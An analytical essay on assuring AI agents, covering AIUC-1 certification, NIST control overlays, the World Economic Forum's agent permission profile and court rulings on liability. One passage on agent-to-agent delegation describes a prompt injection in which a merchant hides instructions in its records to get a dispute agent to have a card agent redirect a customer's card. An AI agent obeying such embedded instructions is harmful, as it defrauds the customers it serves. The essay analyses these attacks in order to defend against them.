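AIUC labels revisions of the standard by quarter. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but two products certified in different quarters may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version each one met.

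### From audit to certificate

A vendor's route to a certificate has five steps.

1. The vendor identifies the agent it wants to certify and works out which requirements apply, given what the agent can do and where it will run.
2. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's policies, settings and records. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same service.
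3. AIUC tests the agent itself, for example by trying to make it take unauthorized actions.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
5. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the vendor goes through a full audit again after a year.

The quarterly tests should catch some lapses of the kind Verizon found between yearly PCI assessments. But if a vendor switches to a new AI model the day after a test, the next outside test could be almost three months away. Until then, buyers depend on the vendor's own checks. The standard requires the vendor to test such a change before release and have a named person approve it.

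In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### The refund agent under AIUC-1

The refund agent's profile contains several entries that AIUC-1 also covers. The right-hand column shows whether the matching control is mandatory.

| Entry in the profile | Closest control in AIUC-1 | Mandatory? |
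|---|---|---|
| Its own credential | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent | No |
| Only the current customer's orders | Access to data limited by task, role and context | Yes |
| Three listed actions and nothing else | Only approved tools, with the details of each call checked before it runs | Yes |
| $100 per refund and $2,000 a day without approval | Rate limits and transaction caps | Yes, but with no figures |
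| A supervisor decides on refunds over $100 | Human approval for sensitive actions | No |
| Log of each refund | A record of every tool call | Yes |
| Approver's name in the log | A record of approvals and of work passed to other agents | No |

The mandatory controls cover much of what keeps a deceived agent from doing serious damage. An agent that meets them should not be able to send money to an unlisted bank account, for example. The largest omission is the approval point, so a vendor could let its agent refund a $240 coffee machine without a supervisor and still qualify, provided that the agent has a cap above $240.

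The standard also doesn't specify which system must enforce the cap. If the vendor's own software counts the refunds, a thief with the agent's token can bypass the count, as the intruder in the Drift breach bypassed Drift's software. A retailer should therefore ask whether its payment service would refuse the refund if the request came from somewhere other than the agent.

The controls on third-party connections have a similar weakness. Vendors must log who connects, when, and what they access, and the standard suggests including the network address. Alerts for an unexpected volume of calls are optional. The standard does not mention restricting a token to approved network addresses, the measure that protected Okta from the Drift thieves. A vendor with good logs could therefore reconstruct the theft of its customers' order histories afterward but might have had no way to stop it.

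### What a buyer learns about the limit

AIUC's submission uses the example of an unauthorized refund to show how evidence should work. The vendor shows its rules for approving tool calls, its transaction limits and its call records. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The report sets out what the tester found, what the vendor fixed and what risk remains.

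Suppose one vendor caps refunds at $100 and another at $10,000. The tester asks the first agent for $101 and the second for $10,001, and both refuse. Both vendors pass this control, even though a single bad refund could cost the second vendor's customers 100 times as much. The certificate shows buyers that a limit exists and that it worked in the test, but not what the limit is.

This is unfortunate, because the limit is probably the easiest thing in the audit to verify. A program that compares two numbers should give the same answer every time, so if it blocks a few attempts just above the limit, that is strong evidence that it works. Tests of an AI model's behaviour are much less conclusive. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, points out that the rate at which a model makes things up depends on the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it.

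The test would probably also miss a dishonest refund claim below the cap. Another requirement provides for outside tests of risks the vendor has defined itself, but these would cover such claims only if the vendor chose to list them.

A certificate for Fin would not cover how a particular shop has set it up either. The shop may have connected a different payment service or raised the refund limit since the vendor's audit. AIUC acknowledges that vendor-level certificates do not show that a specific use is "appropriately configured and controlled".

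The same submission defines an agent's "operating envelope" as the tasks, data, tools, limits, approval requirements and other conditions under which an organization has approved the agent. This envelope is a permission profile. AIUC recommends that banks record it for their riskier systems and reconsider their approval when an agent would go outside it. If every certificate came with the envelope that the auditor had examined, a retailer could quickly compare the $100 agent with the $10,000 one.

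### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and a joint review

Buyers of business software often see two other kinds of assurance, neither of which supplies the refund limit. Zeltser distinguishes them from AIUC-1 as follows.

| | What it examines | Who stands behind the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | AIUC, which accredits them itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI systems | Accredited certification bodies |
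| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could show that the refund agent's vendor has a sound process for setting the agent's limits. A SOC 2 report could show that the vendor controls which employees can log in to its servers. Of the three, only AIUC-1 includes attempts to make the agent misbehave. Zeltser recommends looking for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, because a well-managed company can still release a bad agent, and an agent that tested well can get worse if the company manages it poorly.

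In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations present their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews. Buyers who already ask for SOC 2 may now come across AIUC-1 without looking for it.

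The partnership also somewhat weakens one of Zeltser's points, that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority, because the accountants' body lends it some outside authority. That body would lend more if it, rather than AIUC, decided which auditors were qualified and heard complaints about them.

AIUC-1 is not a substitute for legal compliance. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises the standard for putting the EU's AI Act into practice, but the website AgentCertified objects that it omits several of the Act's duties for deployers, including transparency towards users and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. The objection about transparency seems too strong, because the July text requires vendors to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. The text does not include an assessment of fundamental rights.

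### The ElevenLabs policy

Insurance for agents has become more valuable as ordinary insurers withdraw from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Technology companies can still buy standard liability cover with an AI clause added, but Insurance Thought Leadership notes that insurers price this cover on factors such as revenue and headcount, without evaluating how the AI behaves.

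Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups, describes AIUC's insurance as "priced on the audit", so a vendor whose agent does better in testing should pay less. In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentCertified.

Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs appears to have published the policy's wording, including its exclusions and payout limit. No claim under the policy appears to have become public by December 2026. That is weak evidence that the agents are safe, because companies can settle claims privately and the policy is less than a year old.

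The missing terms matter to a retailer. ElevenLabs holds the policy, so a shop whose voice agent paid out bad refunds would probably have to claim compensation from ElevenLabs under their contract, and the insurer might then reimburse ElevenLabs. The contract could rule out such a claim by making the shop responsible for refunds. The policy could also exclude cases in which a caller tricked the agent without breaking any of its limits.

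Even a generously worded policy might not cover ordinary losses. Suppose the retailer must bear the first $25,000 of a loss, the deductible, before the insurer pays. An attacker who took the refund agent's full $2,000 every day would have taken $24,000 after 12 days, and the insurer would owe nothing until the 13th. The daily cap, by contrast, limits the retailer's loss from the first day.

A fault that affects many shops at once is a bigger risk to the insurer. If a flawed update let attackers take $2,000 a day from each of 1,000 shops, the losses would reach $2 million a day. An insurer cannot estimate this exposure without knowing the shops' refund limits. AIUC advises financial firms and regulators to track this kind of figure, including the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make. An underwriter that bases its prices on the audit would therefore have good reason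 to collect the refund limits, which the certificate omits.

Neely suggests that company directors ask their AI vendors who insures them and what the insurer excluded. A buyer of refund agents could learn more from the exclusions than from the certificate, because the exclusions would show which failures the insurer considered too likely or too expensive to cover.

### Scope, auditors and one company in every role

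Zeltser first criticizes the scope of certification. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data connections to include. A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about orders and leave out the add-on that pays refunds. A buyer who saw only the certificate on the vendor's website might assume it covered both.

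AIUC has since proposed definitions to the Financial Stability Board that would help with this problem. It distinguishes an AI agent from an "agentic system", which includes the tools, permissions, human oversight and other parts around the agent. The July requirements do not contain these definitions. If AIUC adopted them and required certificates to list every tool the auditor had examined, vendors would find it harder to leave the risky part out of the audit without anyone noticing.

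Zeltser also objects that vendors choose their auditors. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" reviews have already damaged confidence in SOC reports. Merchants likewise choose the card industry's scanning companies, which passed a shop with serious flaws. AIUC-1 partly reduces this risk because AIUC conducts the technical tests, so a vendor cannot shop around for a lenient tester. The vendor can still look for an auditor who reads its policies and records less closely.

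Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy parts of the safety and society areas. The July text supports this for society, where a customer service vendor can meet the mandatory controls on cyber attacks and weapons with test results from the company that developed its AI model. The criticism is weaker for safety, where the standard also requires outside tests for harmful answers at least every three months.

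The most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest throughout, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were inflated partly because companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC likewise has a commercial reason to certify more products.

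### Does selling insurance make a certifier careful?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the related argument that developers of advanced AI should be required to carry liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Rating agencies before 2008 had no comparable money at risk if their ratings were wrong.

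The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on the amounts involved. If AIUC certifies and insures an agent with a weak control, the average yearly cost to AIUC is

share of the loss AIUC bears × extra chance of a loss × size of the insured loss

Suppose, for illustration, that the weak control adds a 1% chance of a $1 million insured loss, and AIUC earns $30,000 a year from the vendor's certificate. If AIUC bears the whole loss, the average cost is $10,000, so it still makes money by certifying the agent. Insurers can also pass most of the risk to other insurers. If AIUC kept only a tenth, the cost would fall to $1,000. The founders' argument is much stronger for a control whose failure could cost $50 million, provided that the policy covers that much.

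If a vendor holds the certificate but not the insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay when the vendor fails. The failure could still damage AIUC's reputation, but rating agencies also had reputations to protect and still issued some unreliable ratings.

Even when AIUC insures an agent, it can certify a weak one and charge its vendor a higher premium instead of refusing the certificate. AIUC would then be careful about risk, as its founders say, but buyers would see the same certificate on strong and weak agents. The premium would reflect the difference, but only the vendor and the insurer would know it. Publishing the price per $1 million of cover would let buyers benefit from the insurer's caution.

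AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because if its tests miss a way of tricking refund agents, they could miss it in every product AIUC certifies.

### What claims data would have to show

Insurance claims could eventually show who is right, but counting them would not be enough. Careful vendors are more likely to seek certification, so certified agents might have fewer losses even if the tests did nothing to prevent them. A fair comparison would need certified and uncertified agents with similar tasks, limits and numbers of customers.

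If 1% of uncertified agents had a serious loss each year and certification halved that rate, a study would also need to observe about 4,700 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial", so the market is probably far from producing this much data.

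A comparison within AIUC's own portfolio would test the founders' reply more directly. If having money at stake makes AIUC stricter, the agents it insures should fail less often than similar agents it only certifies. If both groups fail equally often, the insurance is probably not improving the certificate. A second comparison could check whether agents that barely passed the tests later have more losses than agents that passed easily. If they don't, the tests are measuring something other than the risk of loss.

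These comparisons should use all reported losses, not only the claims the insurer paid. Otherwise a policy with a high deductible and many exclusions would make the agents it covers look safe. For each loss, AIUC would need to disclose which control failed and whether the auditor had approved that control.

Near misses would produce evidence sooner than large losses would, because they are more common. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage common categories for near misses, including the type of failure, how long it took to detect, and the control that prevented or limited the loss. AIUC could start by publishing how many agents fail its own quarterly tests, which requirements they fail, and how many vendors it has refused to certify.

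## Government baselines and firm-written profiles

AIUC-1 covers agents in any industry, as do baselines from NIST and the World Economic Forum, neither of which sells certificates or insurance. NIST adapts its catalogue of security controls to different kinds of system. The World Economic Forum has published a blank permission profile for deployers to fill in, which it wrote with Capgemini, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI.

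Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle disputed card charges. When a customer reports a $62 payment they don't recognize, the agent reads the transaction, opens a case, and can temporarily credit the customer while the bank investigates. NIST would give the bank a list of safeguards, and the Forum would give it a form.

### One control, from catalogue to overlay

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for everyone else. Its AC-6 control requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf.

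Few systems need the whole catalogue, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, sets a baseline for each of three impact levels, which depend on how much harm a security failure could do. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. A bank would probably give at least a moderate rating to a system that can credit customers' accounts.

An overlay then adapts the controls to one technology, sector or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select and modify controls, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

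| Layer | What it contributes | Effect on the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | AC-6, least privilege | It may read card disputes but not mortgage files |
| Baseline | AC-6 applies at moderate and high impact | The bank can't skip AC-6 if it follows the baseline |
| Draft overlay for predictive AI | AC-6 covers AI agents as well as people | It should have its own identity and the fewest rights it needs |
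| Overlay for agents | No draft yet | Unknown |

The wording about AI agents comes from an outline NIST (2026) released in January for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. The outline changes only the explanatory discussion of AC-6, not the requirement itself. A bank that followed it would know that the dispute agent needs minimal access, but not whether that means permission to issue a credit of $100 or $10,000.

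An overlay could be more specific. For example, the catalogue lets each organization decide how often to scan for weaknesses, while the January outline proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the AI model, and at other intervals, leaving only those intervals to the organization. Another control in the catalogue requires two people to approve whatever actions the organization names. An overlay for dispute agents could specify "temporary credits over $100", and NIST's method would then supply the kind of default limit that OAuth and PCI DSS lack.

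The method suits organizations that already use it. The outline assumes that the deployer has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, which contains more than 200 controls and enhancements. A small shop with one refund agent probably has not done that work, while a large bank may have done most of it and has auditors who know the codes.

### NIST's work on agents in December 2026

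NIST planned five volumes of overlays, the last of which covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems. It intended to release drafts of the first two by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. As updated on 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both kinds of agent system as proposed use cases, and the only document available for download was the January outline. (The title follows a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) No draft for agents appears to have been released by December.

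A separate NIST project concerns how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked about the sensitivity of data that an agent combines. Limits on individual records would not prevent an agent from revealing sensitive information by combining them. A bank clerk may have permission to read any single dispute, but an agent's summary of every dispute against one merchant could reveal a fraud investigation that the clerk should not know about.

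The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of them and now takes feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series of posts on the subject in October. The centre wants to build a working example in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a guide to it, but Galluzzo still described the project as planned in November.

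The project will start with agents inside a single enterprise, where the deployer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. This would include the dispute agent but not a customer's own agent that files a dispute with the bank, because Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

Deciding what access each agent needs may be a bigger problem for deployers than a lack of better technology. In an August post, NIST notes that narrow, short-lived credentials already exist, and that moving to modern authorization systems doesn't by itself end overly broad access.

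NIST might learn how needs differ between sectors through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, work on open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* announced online workshops planned for April for healthcare, financial services and education. Stevie Bergman, who leads applied systems work at NIST's AI centre, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that NIST's network of experts is helping it identify which standards matter to particular sectors.

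NIST does not seem to have published any findings from the workshops. It asked each applicant for a page on barriers to adopting AI. Banks are more likely to complain about limits that are too tight than ones that are too loose, so a banking baseline based on their answers would be skewed toward loose limits.

### The Forum's seven-section form

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly argues that organizations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which a deployer completes for each use of an agent. A bank that moved its dispute agent into mortgage complaints would need a new profile.

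| Section | What the deployer records | Possible entry for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and owner | Disputed card charges only; owned by the head of disputes |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | US personal customers; the card and dispute systems |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with approval points | Completed below |
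| D. Controls and enforcement | How systems enforce each limit | The payment system refuses a credit over the limit |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests to pass before release and before any wider authority | Results on 500 past disputes |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what changes | Every credit, and every change of AI model |
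| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent and when they must look again | Head of disputes and a risk manager, every six months |

The bank completes sections A to C on paper and designs the controls and tests for D and E. It then builds the controls, tests the agent in a sandbox where it can't do lasting damage, starts monitoring, and collects the signatures. After launch, any change to the agent's authority requires new evidence and new approval.

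The strictest rule is in section D, which requires a technical enforcement point for every limit in section C and prohibits any critical limit from depending only on one AI system watching another. An instruction in the agent's prompt would not satisfy this rule.

### The authority section for a dispute agent

Section C might look like this for the bank's agent. The figures are illustrative.

| Category | Actions |
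|---|---|
| Permitted | Read the disputed payment and the customer's card payments from the past 90 days; open a case; ask for the merchant's records; message the customer; issue temporary credits of up to $100 each and $5,000 a day in total |
| Conditional | Issue a temporary credit over $100 and up to $1,000; reject a claim; cancel and replace a card |
| Prohibited | Issue a credit over $1,000; change a customer's address or phone number; send money to another bank; export customer records |
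| Running costs | At most $2 of computing per case |

The last row covers a risk that the refund agent's profile leaves out. An agent that gets stuck can call an AI model repeatedly, so the Forum suggests capping what the agent may spend on its own operation.

The bank must also keep a register of consequential events, which are actions with a significant effect on the bank or anyone outside it.

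| Event | Why it matters | Can the bank reverse it? | Who approves | Who decides hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit over $100 | The bank may lose the money if the claim is false | Usually, unless the customer has withdrawn it | Disputes officer | Fraud manager |
| Rejecting a claim | The customer bears the loss | Yes, but the customer goes without the money in the meantime | Disputes officer | Complaints manager |
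| Replacing a card | The customer can't use the old one | No | The customer, in the bank's app | Telephone staff |

Unlike most limits on payments, which protect the bank, the entry for rejected claims protects the customer. A bank that fills in the form alone has an obvious reason to require approval for paying a claim, but none to require it for refusing one. The Forum's definition of a consequential event is broad enough to include a refusal, but the bank writes the register and its own staff sign it, so nobody outside the bank has to notice if it leaves refusals out.

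A complete form can also describe a check that doesn't work. Suppose 600 cases a day need a disputes officer and the bank has four officers, each with seven hours for reviews. That leaves

4 × 7 × 60 ÷ 600 = 2.8 minutes per case

which is too little to compare a customer's account with a merchant's records. The Forum recognizes that busy reviewers start to defer to the agent. It recommends rotating them and testing them with cases whose answers the bank already knows. It also accepts fixed rules in software as approval points where volumes are high. But section C is complete once each event has a checkpoint and an approver, whether or not the approver has time to think. A useful addition would be the number of reviews the bank expects each day and the minutes it allows for each.

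### When one agent calls another

The dispute agent may need help from other agents. Under the Forum's rule, an agent that another agent calls may use only the permissions that both of them hold. If P(dispute) and P(card) are the permissions of the dispute agent and of a second agent that manages cards, then the card agent, when the dispute agent calls it, is left with

P(dispute) ∩ P(card)

Where both agents have a limit on the same action, the lower limit applies.

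| Action | Dispute agent | Card agent | Card agent when the dispute agent calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read card payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a card | If the customer approves | Yes | If the customer approves |
| Change an address | No | Yes | No |
| Issue a credit | Up to $100 | No | No |

A fraudulent merchant might hide instructions in the records it sends to the bank, telling the dispute agent to have the card agent change the customer's address and post a new card there. The card agent can normally do both, but under the rule it must refuse to change the address because the dispute agent could not have changed it itself.

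This protection has a drawback, because firms build specialist agents partly so that other agents don't need the specialist's access. Suppose a third agent checks customers' identities by reading scans of their passports, and the dispute agent needs only a yes or no. If the bank applied the rule strictly, it would have to give the dispute agent permission to read passport scans before that agent could ask the question. That is worse for least privilege than letting the specialist use its own access and return one word. A shared standard would probably need an exception for narrow requests like this, with the specialist's owner deciding what the specialist may return.

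The rule also needs more standardization than the form provides. Software can compute the overlap only if both profiles use the same name for the same action, and "replace card" in one profile might be "card:reissue" in the other. The Forum wants profiles to become machine-readable, but it offers only broad categories, such as write access and financial actions, and no common names for specific actions. A single team could agree on names within one bank, but somebody would have to publish names for a bank's agent and a merchant's agent to share. The Forum also leaves open what should happen when two organizations' authorizations conflict.

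The overlap also does not stop each agent's limit from being counted separately, so three agents that can each issue $5,000 of credits a day could together issue $15,000. The Forum warns that agents can breach a policy as a group even when each one passes its own checks.

### Should a standard fix the form or the limits?

A second bank could enter $5,000 on the same form where the first entered $100, and both forms would be complete. A reviewer could see the difference immediately, which is more than a buyer learns from an AIUC-1 certificate. But the comparison would not make the second bank's customers or shareholders any safer unless somebody acted on it.

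In early 2026, NIST consulted on the security and identity of AI agents and heard from both sides of this question. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains some of the technical standards NIST is considering, argues against prescriptive mandates in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, because teams that find security rules too burdensome will cut corners. It wants guidance that directs organizations to practical standards as they emerge. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want the terms of each delegation to be open to audit, so that investigators can distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, asks NIST to compare OAuth with credentials that carry an agent's permissions. All three requests could lead to better forms and better enforcement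 while leaving the bank to choose its own figure.

Other filings come closer to asking for limits. In Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent concrete requests include a profile or overlay written specifically for agents and a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy. The request for an overlay is ambiguous because an overlay can either fill in the catalogue's blanks or only comment on them. Princeton's filing is more specific, putting the reliability that critical infrastructure needs at between 99.9% and 99.999% and contrasting this with today's agents. For a bank that handles 10,000 disputes a day, 99.9% would mean ten mistakes a day and 99.999% one every ten days. A threshold like that could determine whether an agent may act alone.

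The OpenID Foundation's objection is persuasive against a long rulebook but weaker against a few default numbers, because entering a spending limit in a payment system takes far less work than redesigning how agents log in. The foundation also warns that systems without a reliable way to constrain agents fall back on allowing everything. A deployer who must set a limit with no suggested value is in much the same position, and a default would at least give it a starting point to adjust.

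The case against standard limits depends on the limit. A bank for wealthy customers and a small credit union could reasonably choose different maximum credits, but neither has an obvious reason to let a dispute agent change a customer's address and order a replacement card in the same case. Prohibitions on dangerous combinations like this don't depend on a firm's size or prices, so a sector could agree on them first and let each firm set its own amounts, as long as every firm had to state and enforce them. Permissions chosen for each task could then narrow the agent's access further.

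A group of banks could write an overlay for dispute agents from the existing catalogue without waiting for NIST, which describes overlays as a tool for "communities of interest" as well as for single organizations. Any figures in it might carry more weight than the group intended. National Law Review expects NIST to coordinate industry's work without imposing rules, but expects the resulting guidance to become a de facto standard. That status would not by itself determine how a court treats a firm that follows the guidance.

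### Middle courses in Singapore and US finance

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, asks deployers to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and to decide where a person must approve its actions, but leaves the specific figures to them. The World Economic Forum expects governance to differ between settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorization and oversight.

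The Forum divides settings in a similar way, into agents that stay inside one organization, agents from several organizations on one platform, and agents that meet across platforms with nobody in charge. This division suggests where shared rules are worth the effort. While the dispute agent works only with the bank's own systems, the bank can choose its own names and limits, and a poor choice mainly harms the bank and its customers. Once the agent exchanges evidence with merchants' agents, each side needs to know what the other's agent is allowed to do, so definitions that only one side uses no longer work.

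US finance has instead adapted general guidance to its own sector. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of any AI system. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit group of financial firms, adapted it into the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. This version replaces broad principles with specific control objectives. Which objectives apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI, so a small bank with one chatbot has less to do than a large one with hundreds of agents.

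For the dispute agent, a control objective describes what the bank should achieve, such as having a person oversee important decisions, but not the amount at which a disputes officer must step in. The framework and the Forum's form would work well together, since the bank could use the sector's objectives to check that section D omitted nothing important. The bank would still have to decide whether to enter $100 or $5,000 in section C, because neither sets that amount.

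### Evidence from use

NIST's catalogue and baselines are the only part of these designs with a long record. Federal agencies have applied them to ordinary computer systems for years, which shows that large organizations can work with them. That record is weak evidence about agents, and the overlay for agents does not exist yet. The Forum developed its form through working groups, workshops and interviews, calls it an early contribution, and reports no deployment that used it. No public trial appears to have measured whether Singapore's framework or the financial sector's reduced the harm from agents.

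NIST's planned laboratory project could show that products from several vendors can identify an agent, give it narrow permissions and log what it does, but it couldn't show whether real banks would choose sensible limits.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether default limits make agents safer. Researchers would give 20 banks the same dispute agent and the same file of past cases. Ten would receive the Forum's form with the amounts blank, and ten would receive it with $100 already entered as a default they could change. The researchers would then compare each bank's ceiling with the credits its cases needed, and calculate how much an attacker could take in a day under each profile. If the banks with blank forms set ceilings of $1,000 for disputes that are mostly under $80, the case for standard limits would be much stronger. If they mostly chose $75 and the other banks kept the $100,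 the default would have made the agents less safe.

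## Liability when a shared standard was followed

A retailer that copies its $100 refund limit from an industry profile may expect the profile to protect it in court. US courts generally treat compliance with a common standard as evidence of reasonable care, which negligence law requires, but they can still find that the standard was inadequate. The best-known authority for this is The T.J. Hooper, a case about two tugboats.

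### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale rose off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had sheltered the previous afternoon, partly because of a weather report. The Montrose and Hooper missed an evening forecast of stronger winds because the only radios aboard, the masters' private sets, did not work.

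In *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeals court held tugs liable for lacking reliable radio receivers, even though only one company in the trade supplied them. A receiver cost little and would have brought the storm warning. Hand reasoned that an industry's habits usually match reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, so "Courts must in the end say what is required". The barges also leaked and had broken pumps, and the court upheld an order making tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the coal on board.

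Hand's famous passage goes further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so he had no settled custom to overrule and only had to side with the more careful owners. Later US courts have still relied on the broader statement. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database of citations, lists examples from New Jersey in 2003 and a federal appeals court in 2005.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the underlying comparison as a formula. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution when

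B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a retailer could require a warehouse scan before each refund for $3,000 a year, and the scan would remove a 10% yearly chance of a $50,000 loss to other people. The expected loss is $5,000, so a retailer that skips the scan looks careless even if the shared profile never mentions scans. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but a claimant's lawyer can make the same argument without them.

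### The airline chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

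In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

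Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The ruling therefore does not show how much testing would have counted as reasonable care.

A permission profile like the refund agent's would probably not have changed the result. The chatbot's fault was an inaccurate statement, and a profile that lets an agent message customers also lets it send inaccurate messages. The chatbot made no payments and opened no forbidden records. Even if a spending limit stops an agent from paying a C$650 refund, a customer can still rely on the agent's promise of one.

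A stricter profile might have helped by requiring the chatbot to answer fare questions with passages copied from the policy page. A program can check a copied passage far more easily than free prose. Records of that rule and its tests would also have given Air Canada some evidence of care, which it lacked.

### Statutes that reward compliance

Some US states give compliance more legal weight than ordinary evidence. *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, in the Ohio Revised Code, provides a defence for firms that suffer a data breach. *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors*, in the Revised Code of Washington, sets the state's rule on stolen card data. *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in the Texas Business and Commerce Code, provides a defence for AI systems that has been in force since January 2026.

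| | Trigger | What the firm must prove | Liability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | A tort claim that poor security led to a data breach | It kept and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Contract claims; harm other than data breaches |
| Washington | A bank's claim for the cost of replacing cards after a breach | The card data was encrypted, or an assessor validated PCI DSS compliance within the past year | Every claim outside this section of the law |
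| Texas | An action by the state attorney general under the AI act | It discovered its own violation in one of the listed ways | Private claims under other laws |

Ohio's defence is the most likely to make a permission profile useful in court. Suppose an Ohio retailer's chat agent holds a token that can read every support case, and thieves use it to copy customers' bank details, much as they used Drift's tokens. If the customers sue for negligence, the retailer can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to NIST SP 800-53, one of the listed frameworks. That framework includes least privilege, so the customers would ask why a chat agent could read every case. A permission profile that explained and limited the access would be useful evidence for the retailer, but it would help the customers if the retailer had not enforced it.

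The Ohio Revised Code calls for a programme suited to the firm's size, resources and activities, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. A small shop therefore doesn't need a programme as extensive as a bank's. It doesn't need a certificate either, but it must persuade the court that it conformed to a listed framework. AIUC-1 is not listed, and PCI DSS counts only alongside another listed framework. Firms have a year to catch up when a framework changes, which is generous given how quickly attacks on agents develop.

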